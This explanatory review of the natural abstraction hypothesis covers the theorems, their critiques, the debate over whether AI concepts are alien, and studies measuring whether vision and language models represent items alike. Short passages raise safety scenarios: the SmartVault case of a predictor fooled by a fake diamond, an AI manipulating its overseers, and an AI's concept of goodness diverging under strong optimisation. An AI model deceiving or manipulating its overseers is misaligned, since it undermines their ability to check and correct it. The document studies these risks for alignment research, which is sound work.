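In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, the researchers who proved the theorem acknowledge this weakness. They say that one version does tolerate small differences. It is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. A full solution would be valuable because it would cover any subject on which a superintelligent AI predicted only slightly better than people.

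### The critique of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the main published critique of Wentworth's programme. They agreed with him that it matters a great deal whether AI systems learn human concepts, and they thought intuition and examples substantially supported many of his claims. But they argued that the theorems supported them much less than readers might suppose.

Some of their objections have since lost force. The theorems of the time mostly described infinite limits. One of them, the telephone theorem, shows that when information passes along an endless chain of variables, like a whispered message in the children's game, each piece is in the long run either preserved perfectly or lost. Chan and colleagues objected that useful concepts apply at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but nobody in another galaxy could detect it. Wentworth agreed.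 The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it needs only two observations and gives explicit bounds on the error. It also comes with full proofs, whereas some of the earlier work had only sketches.

Another objection is that redundancy depends on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, each one reveals which side the pair is on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those terms the redundancy disappears. Wentworth's answer is that physics is local, so some ways of dividing things up are much more sensible than others, and no learner would begin with variables that mix distant patches of space. One of the critics remained sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that does mix them. The 2025 theorem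 doesn't resolve the dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the observations.

The objection about encoding seems more damaging. Information theory measures whether one variable determines another, but not how hard the calculation is. Chan and colleagues point to functions from cryptography that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is the product of two very large prime numbers and Alice's is the smaller prime, his determines hers, but nobody may be able to calculate hers from his. Wentworth accepted this criticism at once and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem still guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth's hopes for AI safety depend on that translation also being fairly short, and no theorem yet shows that it is.

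The mathematics also doesn't establish that training will lead real systems to use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give sensible informal reasons to expect it. Every mediating latent determines the natural one, so the natural latent is the most compact explanation of the connection between the observations. A system that can carry only limited information should therefore tend to keep it. The natural latent also contains everything that each observation reveals on its own, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it.

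Chan and colleagues also worried that nearly two years after Wentworth announced his tests, nobody had run a major one. Wentworth replied that he had done some simple checks on small networks trained on handwritten digits, and that he was still working out what to measure. He and Lorell don't think the theory is ready for today's chatbots. One of them wrote in the forum discussion of their theorem that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused". They rely on other people's experiments for evidence about real networks.

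### Looking for the diamond

In 2022 Wentworth sketched how natural abstractions might solve the SmartVault problem. He treats the frames of the predicted video as the observations. The frames resemble one another because they show the same room, so there should be a summary that, once known, leaves most of them nearly independent. That summary would include whatever appears in many frames, such as the diamond's shape, its position and any small flaw in its surface.

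Suppose that halfway through the video, somebody puts a screen showing a fake diamond in front of the camera. If the real diamond has a tiny scratch and the fake doesn't, the scratch in the early frames doesn't help the predictor predict the late ones. The two diamonds are separate abstractions in the predictor's model, even though people can't tell them apart. In principle, a reporter could detect that the diamond in the video had changed.

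Wentworth limits this argument to imperfect fakes. A screen that replayed old footage of the real diamond would also show the scratch. To cover such cases, a reporter would need the predictor's estimate of what is behind the screen. But an efficient predictor might not calculate that, since it only has to predict the picture. Wentworth suggests that if the predictor has learned how objects move and persist, researchers could use what it learned to simulate the scene themselves.

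He also admits a more basic gap, which is that the method mixes everything the frames share, including the diamond, the wall and the lighting, into a single summary. A reporter needs to pick out the diamond. Chan and colleagues later made the same point about the theory as a whole. If two features of a gear, such as its speed and temperature, are both redundant, then so is any blend of the two, and the mathematics didn't single out speed and temperature as the real concepts.

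Wentworth's proposed remedy starts from a procedure called resampling. A program repeatedly picks one variable, such as a pixel, and replaces its value with a random one that fits all the others. Information stored in only one place disappears much sooner than information with many copies. If the program resampled the diamond's pixels more often than the rest, it would lose information about the diamond sooner than information about the wall, and this difference might separate the two. He hadn't worked out the mathematics when he wrote the sketch.

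Under the 2025 theorem, we can instead choose the observations more narrowly. Two views of the diamond have different information in common than two patches of the wall do, so each pair would have its own natural latent. But somebody still has to decide which parts of the world to compare, and Wentworth and Lorell describe matching words to the right natural latents as hard work still to be done.

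## The doubters: alien concepts and fragile convergence

Wentworth's optimism depends on the world having compact summaries and on capable minds, including human ones, settling on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees because he thinks many of the concepts safety depends on aren't summaries of the outside world. Other doubters accept that powerful AIs will think alike, but expect their concepts to diverge from human ones. Still others accept that networks agree with people today, but think this agreement depends on conditions that could change.

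### Yudkowsky in 2022 and 2024

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made his best-known statement on the subject in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He wrote that an AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Nobody could interpret the huge tables of numbers inside it, and he thought that anyone who managed to would very likely find little that translated into human thinking.

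That now looks too strong as a description of language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that researchers can understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A participant in a forum discussion also argued against total alienness. An AI that shared no concepts with people could not use their physics books, so it would have to rediscover electrons by slow experiment. It would also be bad at manipulating people. Any AI that understands enough human science to become dangerous soon should therefore understand a good deal about human values too.

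In 2024 Wentworth quoted the "utterly alien" passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* to summarize what he disagreed with. Yudkowsky replied that he expected noticeable overlap between an AI's ontology and ours wherever concepts serve only to predict the natural world, and that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions and about what things can be used for. A handle, for instance, is a part that suits a human hand, and a robot that lifts things by suction might not need the category. He expected the largest differences in reflective concepts, which depend partly on the thinker's own internals.

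It isn't clear that he had changed his mind. He called the 2022 list a collection of "individual rants" and said he wasn't particularly happy with it, and the 2024 reply is a forum comment. But the 2024 version is harder to answer, because finding recognisable concepts of apples or electrons inside a network doesn't refute it.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy to understand depends on how much the reader can hold in mind at once, what they already know and which kinds of step tire them, so nobody could tell from the proof alone. People tend to miss this because they experience the ease or difficulty as a property of the proof.

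An AI might draw the boundary of "easy" in a different place than we do. Yudkowsky thinks it might also lack the concept entirely, because it may have nothing like effort. It might instead have a separate category for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem, or it might only distinguish what it can predict from what it can't. He allows that "easy to understand" could be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

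He counts human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective. Another participant in the discussion agreed about values because people care a great deal about their own states, such as happiness and pain, and want some control over their own futures. A robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would have a much less reflective goal, which would involve the robot itself only if it were blue. Corrigibility seems to be reflective in a similar way. For example, whether an AI has informed its overseers or manipulated them depends partly on how those people reason and what they would object to.

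Participants disagreed about which concepts are reflective. One offered "marriage" as a concept that isn't, alongside "apple" and "gluon". Another pointed out that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say two people were never married while their neighbours say they were. Still, if Yudkowsky is roughly right, an experiment that compares how networks and people arrange photographs of objects tests the concepts he already expects them to share.

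### Why an AI might need our values to predict us

The best reply in the same discussion is that human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people. An AI that predicts people, or anything people strongly influence, therefore needs variables for what is inside them. People act enough like agents with goals that it is efficient to model them that way, so an efficient model should contain human values fairly explicitly.

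The participant who made this argument extended it, with less confidence, to the values people would reach if they thought longer. Someone watching a young cousin grow up can often make a useful guess about what the cousin will come to care about. Another participant objected that people's professed values often differ from what they pursue. The reply was that a good predictor needs both, because professed values also affect what people say and do. Similarly, a teacher who wants to predict students' mistakes benefits from knowing the right answer.

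This reply weakens the claim that an AI would have no such concepts. What people find easy to understand is a fact about people, and people are part of the AI's environment. We could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy ourselves. Someone else in the discussion noted that an AI that never learned this about us might also be bad at persuading us, because it might choose arguments that nobody could follow.

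A system can predict people's judgments without using their concepts. An AI answering exam questions in ordinary English could reason about what the questions mean, or it could model the examiner as a physical system and work out which answers would be marked correct. The second approach works as long as there is a real examiner to predict. If the AI then has to judge what an absent person would approve of, it must rely on a model of that person built from its own concepts, which may not match the person's judgments in new situations. Modelling an examiner atom by atom would take an enormous amount of computation, so the danger is more plausible if there are descriptions of people that require little computation but differ from the ones people use.

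An AI could also represent human values without adopting them. The participant who expected to find human values represented inside an AI saw little reason for the AI's own values to resemble them by default, and thought the prediction mattered mainly because it would make some research easier. Yudkowsky guessed that most of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at a chosen concept, but Wentworth also doubts that it can.

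### Powerful AIs that agree with each other but not with us

Yudkowsky argues that concepts diverge where they depend on the particular mind. On another pessimistic view, powerful AIs will have much the same ontology as one another, but it will differ from ours. A participant in the forum debate called this the "strong negation" of the natural abstraction hypothesis. They believed it because they expected very powerful systems to all arrive at similar ways of modelling the world, and they admitted the irony that this reason sounds like the hypothesis itself.

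Doubters argue that human concepts suit minds with human limits. We treat a coin toss as random because we can't measure the coin's spin and the air currents and calculate how it will land. A system that could do so would have less use for the idea of a fair coin. It might also use high-level regularities that people haven't discovered or that involve too many parts for a person to keep in mind. Two AIs with the same extra capacity could drop the same human approximations and adopt the same replacements.

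The history of biology offers a mild example. Many whalers called the whale a fish. Biologists who compared anatomy and ancestry classed it as a mammal, and biologists everywhere now agree. Two AI systems could similarly agree with each other, but not with a whaler, about which of three animals is most like a whale.

| | Most similar to a whale |
|---|---|
| AI system A | Hippopotamus |
| AI system B | Hippopotamus |
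| Whaler | Shark |

The two AIs agree with each other on this item but not with the whaler. A whaler could learn what a mammal is, though. The pessimistic view is frightening only if people can't learn some of the new concepts, or if the old concepts have no short translation into the new ones.

We can't tell from the similarity between AIs whether this view is right. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AIs converging on human concepts, a 40% chance to their converging on alien ones, and a 20% chance to their not converging. If they then learn that AIs do converge, the first two possibilities each rise from 40% to 50%. The discovery would still have some practical value, since researchers who learned to translate one AI's ontology could reuse much of the work on the next.

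To separate the two possibilities, researchers have to track how similar AIs are to people as the AIs improve. On the pessimistic view, the similarity could rise while AIs catch up with human abilities and fall once they surpass them. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) found that among 162 vision models, those with more of the widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better, so the models don't appear to be agreeing with one another while diverging from people. But a system may not need to go beyond human concepts to recognise everyday objects.

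A more powerful mind could also add new concepts without losing the old ones. Physicists who learn quantum mechanics still think about chairs, because that is the easiest way to predict what happens in a room. Pessimists have to explain why an AI wouldn't keep most human concepts for the same reason, since it can't measure every physical detail either, such as the spin of every coin.

### Sharks, dolphins and convergent abstractions

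People who hold the third position accept that today's AI systems agree with each other and with people, but ask how much of that agreement would survive if conditions changed. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, compares learned concepts with the bodies of sharks and dolphins. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors, but both needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and they evolved a similar shape. That shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

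According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, learners form the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments. Some of those pressures are very general. For example, computation uses energy, which favors compact descriptions. An apple's position and momentum can often replace the roughly 10²⁵ numbers needed to describe it atom by atom. The essay's author expects almost anything that models the world to find this shortcut, including animal brains and video-compression software.

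Some concepts depend on narrower conditions than others. The author would expect visiting aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects, because they live under the same physics. If they also live at our scale and act in similar surroundings, they should have something like our categories of liquids, containers and tools. They would probably have the concepts of apples, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

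Language models would have all of these concepts because they learned from human data. A later system that learned mostly from its own experiments might have the concept of an object but lack our concept of a promise. One forum contributor argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, tends to reinforce whatever the system already does and often gets stuck on a solution that is only locally good. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, the convergence of models that learned from huge collections of text becomes a weaker guide to future systems.

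The hypothesis is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, because a natural latent in the world is one good reason for learners to agree. But the theorems don't show whether a learner will keep its abstractions when its design or goal changes. The author also argues that most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker hypothesis equally well, since similar learners would agree either way. The main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs but disagree with them about images found by searching for such disagreements.

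On safety, the author worries most about the concept of goodness. Some people take the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as evidence that training found a general and perhaps natural abstraction of good. If so, a capable learner trained on human data might get close enough to goodness for some of alignment to work, and handing decisions to AIs would look safer. But if the model's concept matches ours only under particular conditions, the two could agree in very many cases and still diverge when a powerful system optimises for one of them. The author doesn't know which is true, and worries that the two situations could look the same until it is too late.

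One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every capable learner has to predict well and use little time and memory. If those two pressures are enough to produce agreement, the convergent abstraction hypothesis isn't really an alternative to Wentworth's. Another commenter used the example of wings to argue that their repeated evolution and the physical laws of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

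This is a good objection where the laws leave few options, but they often leave several. Birds and bats both have to produce lift, but a bird's wing has feathers and a bat's has skin stretched over long fingers. Universal pressures could likewise fix the outline of a concept and leave its details to the learner's history, and a system that optimises hard might exploit those details. The commenter who called the pressures universal also guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction. Someone else traced human moral instincts to life as an intelligent social primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and suggested that intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not share our idea of good. So some people who reject the hypothesis in general might still accept its warning about values.

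### Different sensors and different goals

The 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further, arguing that when systems converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are similar to each other.

Two systems with identical goals could explore the same place, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first would form a concept of blue. The author expects defenders of natural abstractions to dismiss this case because the second system never received colour information. But they would have to make similar exceptions for systems with different environments, memory limits or goals. After enough exceptions, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

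To show the effect of goals, the author describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Player B scores points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the four-by-four middle.

With unlimited memory, A could store a separate rule for each square and colour, which makes 72 rules. If it has to use a short program, it needs only four rules, but they rely on the categories "top half" and "bottom half". B, under the same limit, needs "rim" and "middle". The players see the same grid and have the same memory, but their categories are unrelated. Each half of the grid contains ten rim squares and eight middle ones, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it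 is on the rim.

A defender of natural abstractions replied that most of these exceptions are unnecessary. Systems with different sensors just have to be more capable before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Different goals shouldn't prevent convergence either, provided that the goals require general abilities and the systems achieve them. If such systems failed to converge, the defender said, it would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

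The grid game doesn't meet that condition, since each player needs only one narrow skill. The defender argued that in a richer world, a system can avoid natural abstractions only by accepting wrong predictions or using exponentially more computation or data. Less capable systems may each use different abstractions, but these should all come from the same natural set.

Another commenter suggested putting both players on one board. A would then have to predict B's moves and would learn "rim" and "middle" to do so. Yudkowsky received the same reply about human values, and it has the same weakness here, because A could understand B's categories perfectly and still keep turning the top of the rim black.

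### What each position predicts

Nearly all these positions allow today's networks to resemble one another on ordinary photographs and text, so that resemblance gives little reason to favor one position over another. They disagree about which concepts AIs share with people, and about what happens when AIs become more capable or learn in a different way. Some predictions in the table follow from the defenders' arguments, but the defenders haven't stated them.

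| Position | AIs compared with one another | AIs compared with people | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Agreement grows with general ability, even between systems with different goals | Agreement on most concepts people have words for | Very capable systems in one environment that keep using different concepts |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | No clear prediction | Almost nothing translates well | Recognisable concepts throughout large networks |
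| Yudkowsky, 2024 | No clear prediction | Most overlap on the natural world, less on actions, least on reflective concepts | Values that match as closely as electrons do |
| Powerful AIs converge away from us | Agreement grows | Agreement may rise at first, then falls as AIs outgrow human limits | AIs far more capable than people that still use human concepts |
| Convergent abstractions | Agreement when design, data and training are similar | Agreement after learning from human data, which may break under new training or strong optimisation | Agreement that survives large changes in all of these |
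| Concepts depend on sensors and goals | Agreement only between similar systems | Agreement only if the AI resembles people in the relevant ways | Systems with very different goals that form the same concepts |

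## Do networks come to arrange the world alike?

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks grow more alike as they become more capable. Researchers test this by scoring how similarly two networks arrange the same items. Since 2024, much of the dispute has been about what the scores mean.

### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN, depends only on which items a network places closest together. Suppose two networks, A and B, process the same n items. For each item i, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and work out what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average of these shares:

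mKNN = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The part between the bars is the number of items that appear in both lists. The score is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks, and 0 if no item shares any neighbours between the two networks.

The two networks can take different kinds of input. For example, a vision model can process photographs from Wikipedia while a language model processes their captions. Each photograph and its caption count as one item.

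Here is an invented example with five captioned photographs and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fox, dog | Dog, lorry | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | Fox, cat | Cat, lorry | 1 of 2 |
| Fox | Cat, dog | Dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Bus | Lorry, dog | Lorry, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Lorry | Bus, dog | Bus, cat | 1 of 2 |

The average of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.6. The fox scores 1 although its neighbours come in a different order, because the order within a list doesn't matter. The distances don't matter either, so the bus and the lorry could be almost identical in one model and only loosely related in the other.

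A score of 0.6 is only 0.1 above chance. Two networks with randomly chosen neighbours would average 0.5, since each list contains two of the four possible neighbours. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for lists of k neighbours and a set of n items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every number in the two networks' kernels, their tables of pairwise similarities. Let K be the table for network A and L the table for network B. We first centre both tables, which means adjusting the entries so that each row and column averages zero. Then

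CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The top of the fraction is large when pairs with high values in one table also have high values in the other. The bottom cancels differences in overall scale, so doubling every number in a network's vectors doesn't change the score. The two invented networks in the first section, which had the same inner products for the cat, the dog and the lorry, would have a CKA of exactly 1.

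A third score comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by similarity in each network and measures how well the two rankings correlate.

CKA and RSA scores also depend on unrelated pairs. Two networks could represent oranges and lemons as equally similar and still score lower because they differ on how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues, who give the example of the orange and Bill Gates, thought that precise agreement on such pairs might not matter.

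### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues began with 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training task. They tested each model's general ability on a set of visual tasks, grouped the models by their results, and calculated mKNN within each group. The models that solved more tasks were more like one another than the weaker models were.

The better-known result compares vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, with k = 10, and measured each language model's ability by how well it predicted text from the web. Language models that predicted better were more similar to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, had the highest similarity scores, as one would expect,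 but the trend also appeared with DINOv2, a family of vision models that learns from images alone.

The scores were low. The highest was 0.16 out of a possible 1, so even the best pair of models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours on average. That is still about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

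They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. When they altered CKA to count only near neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods got smaller. Switching scores after seeing the results weakens the evidence a little, although the example of the orange and Bill Gates shows a sensible reason for doing it.

Part of the gap may come from the captions. A photograph of an apple shows whether it is red or green, but the word "apple" doesn't, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two networks can't arrange items identically if their inputs contain different information. Huh and colleagues tested this with captions of different lengths for the same pictures and found that more detailed captions produced higher similarity.

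These experiments compare networks with one another, so they don't by themselves show that networks are converging on a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors learned from different kinds of data share a structure of meanings, but rejects this further claim. Huh and colleagues describe the end point as a probability distribution over events in the world, and the paper objects that representations can't converge to a distribution, because a distribution isn't a representation. The objection is partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues also write of a representation *of* that distribution. But it does identify a gap in the evidence, because two networks could become more alike without either becoming more accurate.

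### How unrelated networks can score well

Maria Brbić, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, and two colleagues started by asking why two random networks that have learned nothing should score as similar. She describes this question in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace the problem to the size of the networks. If two networks each assign every item a long list of random numbers, an item's inner product with itself is large because it is a sum of squares. Its inner product with any other item is small by comparison because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Both networks' tables of inner products therefore have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. CKA counts this as agreement, even though the networks have in common only that each item resembles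 itself.

The chance level of CKA grows with a network's width, the number of entries in its vectors. For width d and n items, it is on the order of d/n when d is small compared with n. When d and n are both 1,024, random vectors have a CKA of about 0.5, and this approaches 1 as d increases further. The networks in the original comparison had between 0.19 and 8 times as many dimensions as items. Since more capable networks tend to be wider, CKA could rise with ability even if the networks were not becoming more alike.

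The problem remains even when two networks share a pattern. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of items, CKA can approach 1 as the networks get wider, however weak the shared pattern is. The chance level of mKNN, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

Depth causes a second problem. Each layer of a network has its own representation of the input, and nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model to compare with which layer of a language model. Researchers usually try every combination and report the highest score. A network with 40 layers and one with 80 give 3,200 combinations, and the highest of 3,200 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper networks allow more combinations, so their best scores tend to be higher even if their representations are no more alike.

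### Shuffling the captions

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues use a procedure they call null calibration. They shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a cathedral might be paired with a caption about a beetle, and any remaining similarity must be due to chance. They then search all the layer combinations for the highest score, just as they do with the real pairs, and repeat this with hundreds of different shuffles. The resulting scores show how high unrelated representations of that width and depth can score.

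Let s be the score with the real pairs and τ the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

s_corrected = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, if a CKA of 0.6 comes from networks with a threshold of 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. They calculated how strongly each kind of score correlated with the language model's ability.

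| Score | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (the version above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction removes much of the trend in CKA but barely changes the trend in mKNN. These correlations measure how consistently similarity rises with ability, not how similar the models are. A similarity score that rose only from 0.10 to 0.14 could still have a correlation with ability near 1.

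After the correction, all 204 pairs of models were still more alike than chance would explain, by CKA as well as by mKNN. Gröger and colleagues undermined the evidence that the overall similarity measured by CKA *grows* as models improve. A correlation of 0.45 remains, though it is weaker than before.

They also tested whether the models agree about the distances between near neighbours, using a version of CKA in which only very close pairs have much influence. The raw scores were near 1, but the corrected scores were near zero. This was a harsh test, because at that setting hardly any two different items count as close in either model, leaving few pairs to compare.

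Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the original claim, since two networks that arranged everything identically would also have identical neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

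In a set of only 1,024 items, two models may give an item the same nearest neighbour because the set contains nothing more similar. If the set has only two photographs of cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent model. With millions of photographs, the models could reasonably differ. A vision model might place a car closest to another car seen from the same angle, while a language model might place its caption closest to one about the same make of car.

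Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding items to the comparison set. They still looked up neighbours only for the original 1,024 items, using DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Comparison set | mKNN, k = 1 | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 image-caption pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million image-caption pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In the larger set, fewer than one in a hundred of the ten nearest neighbours matched between the models. This is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size. But two models with the same representation would agree on every neighbour in a set of any size.

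When k instead grew with the set, at k = n/100 (about 10 neighbours out of 1,024, or 150,000 out of 15 million), the score stayed roughly the same. So the models still place an item in the same broad group, but they differ in which members of that group are closest to it.

Any two models that aren't identical will find it harder to pick the same ten neighbours from millions of items than from a smaller set, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared 59% to 62% of their single nearest neighbours at every set size, and two sizes of DINOv2 shared 35% to 45%. The models in each pair have similar designs and training, so high scores are less surprising. But agreement between DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which were trained by different methods, was also much more stable than agreement between vision and language models.

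The fall also persisted when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again for each set size, and when they tried other vision and language models. It persisted even when they replaced a million Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words each, although the longer descriptions raised the scores overall. Comparisons of text with video and with audio, on sets of up to 100,000 items, showed the same decline.

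Another of their experiments shows how mKNN can mislead. They started with one image per caption and gradually added more, up to 12 per caption. At k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The models hadn't changed, but the vision model's neighbor lists had filled up with other images for the same caption, and the language model had no matching extra items. A low mKNN therefore can't count as evidence of a real difference without a comparison like the one with two language models.

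### Broad outlines and fine order

Koepke and colleagues also compared the models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, this time with long captions for every picture. They used the similarity between two vision models as a ceiling, since we can expect about that much agreement from good models that see the same pictures.

A vision model and a language model reached 83–92% of that ceiling by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA. The scores differ because a few broad directions of variation largely determine CKA, whereas RSA gives equal weight to the position of every pair in the ranking. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three broadest directions in each model, the correlation between the rankings was 0.75. Restoring the rest lowered it to 0.55. For two vision models, restoring them barely lowered the correlation. The narrower directions aren't just noise, because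 each model also uses them to order the items, but the vision and language models use them differently.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their own results complicates this: within a single ImageNet class, the rankings reached 77–85% of the ceiling, much closer than the rankings of all the photographs together. So a vision model and a language model partly agree about which of two spaniels looks more like a third. Much of the disagreement in the overall ranking may come from pairs that have little to do with each other, such as a spaniel and a teapot. Vision and language models therefore share some detail, but less than two vision models do.

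Richer captions improved agreement until they reached 100–250 words, after which it levelled off below the ceiling. Missing information explains part of the gap between vision and language, but probably not all of it.

### Whether the trend continues

If similarity rises with ability, language models released since the original study should be more similar to vision models than their predecessors. Koepke and colleagues checked this on 55 language models. They fitted a straight line to 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict how similar 36 newer ones would be to the vision model DINOv2.

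R² measures the quality of the predictions. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average value, and negative for worse ones. With ability measured by how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, R² was 0.49, and with a test of common sense it was 0.30. With tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. The newer models did better on those four tests, but they weren't correspondingly closer to DINOv2.

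The predictions failed even for newer models that developers hadn't trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. Many models now get this extra training, and it might pull them away from vision models, but it doesn't seem to explain all the failures. The predictions also failed for CKA and RSA on all six tests, even after null calibration.

This is good evidence that the original line doesn't continue indefinitely, but it doesn't establish that language models have stopped converging with vision models in general. Koepke and colleagues compared the newer language models with DINOv2 models of four sizes, without also improving the vision models, so DINOv2 might be limiting the similarity. A language model also may not need to learn more about photographs to get better at arithmetic.

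The size of the comparison set also matters here. Among a million items, stronger language models were no closer than weaker ones to the vision model DINOv2 when the comparison used each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10). The trend towards closer agreement reappeared when Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the items, or 10,000 neighbours. As language models improved, they agreed more with vision models about broad groups, but there was no matching improvement on close neighbours.

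### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues contrasted a local score, mKNN, with global ones such as CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out a second difference. mKNN records only *which* items are related, while CKA also depends on *how* similar they are. So CKA's trend might have weakened because networks disagree about either the overall layout or the distances.

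To separate the two explanations, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest way to connect everything. Suppose a county wants to link all its villages by road, directly or through other villages, with as little road as possible. For n villages it needs n − 1 roads. In the same way, You and colleagues link all the items in a network's representation, and then count how many of the links are the same in both networks:

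tree overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

where T_A and T_B are the two sets of links.

You et al. applied this score to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items and the same shuffling correction. Every pair shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally increased with model size. It also closely tracked mKNN, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that networks converge on relations across the whole set of items, not only within small neighbourhoods.

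The tree may be less global than it sounds, though. It always includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to anything. Those links make up at least half of the tree, so we would expect a close match with mKNN. You et al. acknowledge that individual links needn't be long. The overlap is evidence that networks share many relations, but weaker evidence that they arrange the major groups in the same way overall.

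To test distances, they gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two networks agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t)

D_A and D_B are the lengths of the link in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale. t sets the tolerance, and a smaller t requires closer agreement. They weighted the shared neighbours in mKNN the same way. The second column below shows the weight the formula gives to a link that is 10% longer in one network, and the other columns show how much of the original score remained.

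| Tolerance t | Weight for a 10% difference | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall to about 5% is less dramatic than it looks, because at that tolerance two lengths have to agree to within about 1% to get even a third of the full weight. The first two rows suggest that the distances between related items typically differ by something like 10–20%. That may not be close agreement, because in spaces with very many dimensions, as EPFL explains, many unrelated items can be nearly the same distance from one another, so a 10% difference could change which of them is nearest.

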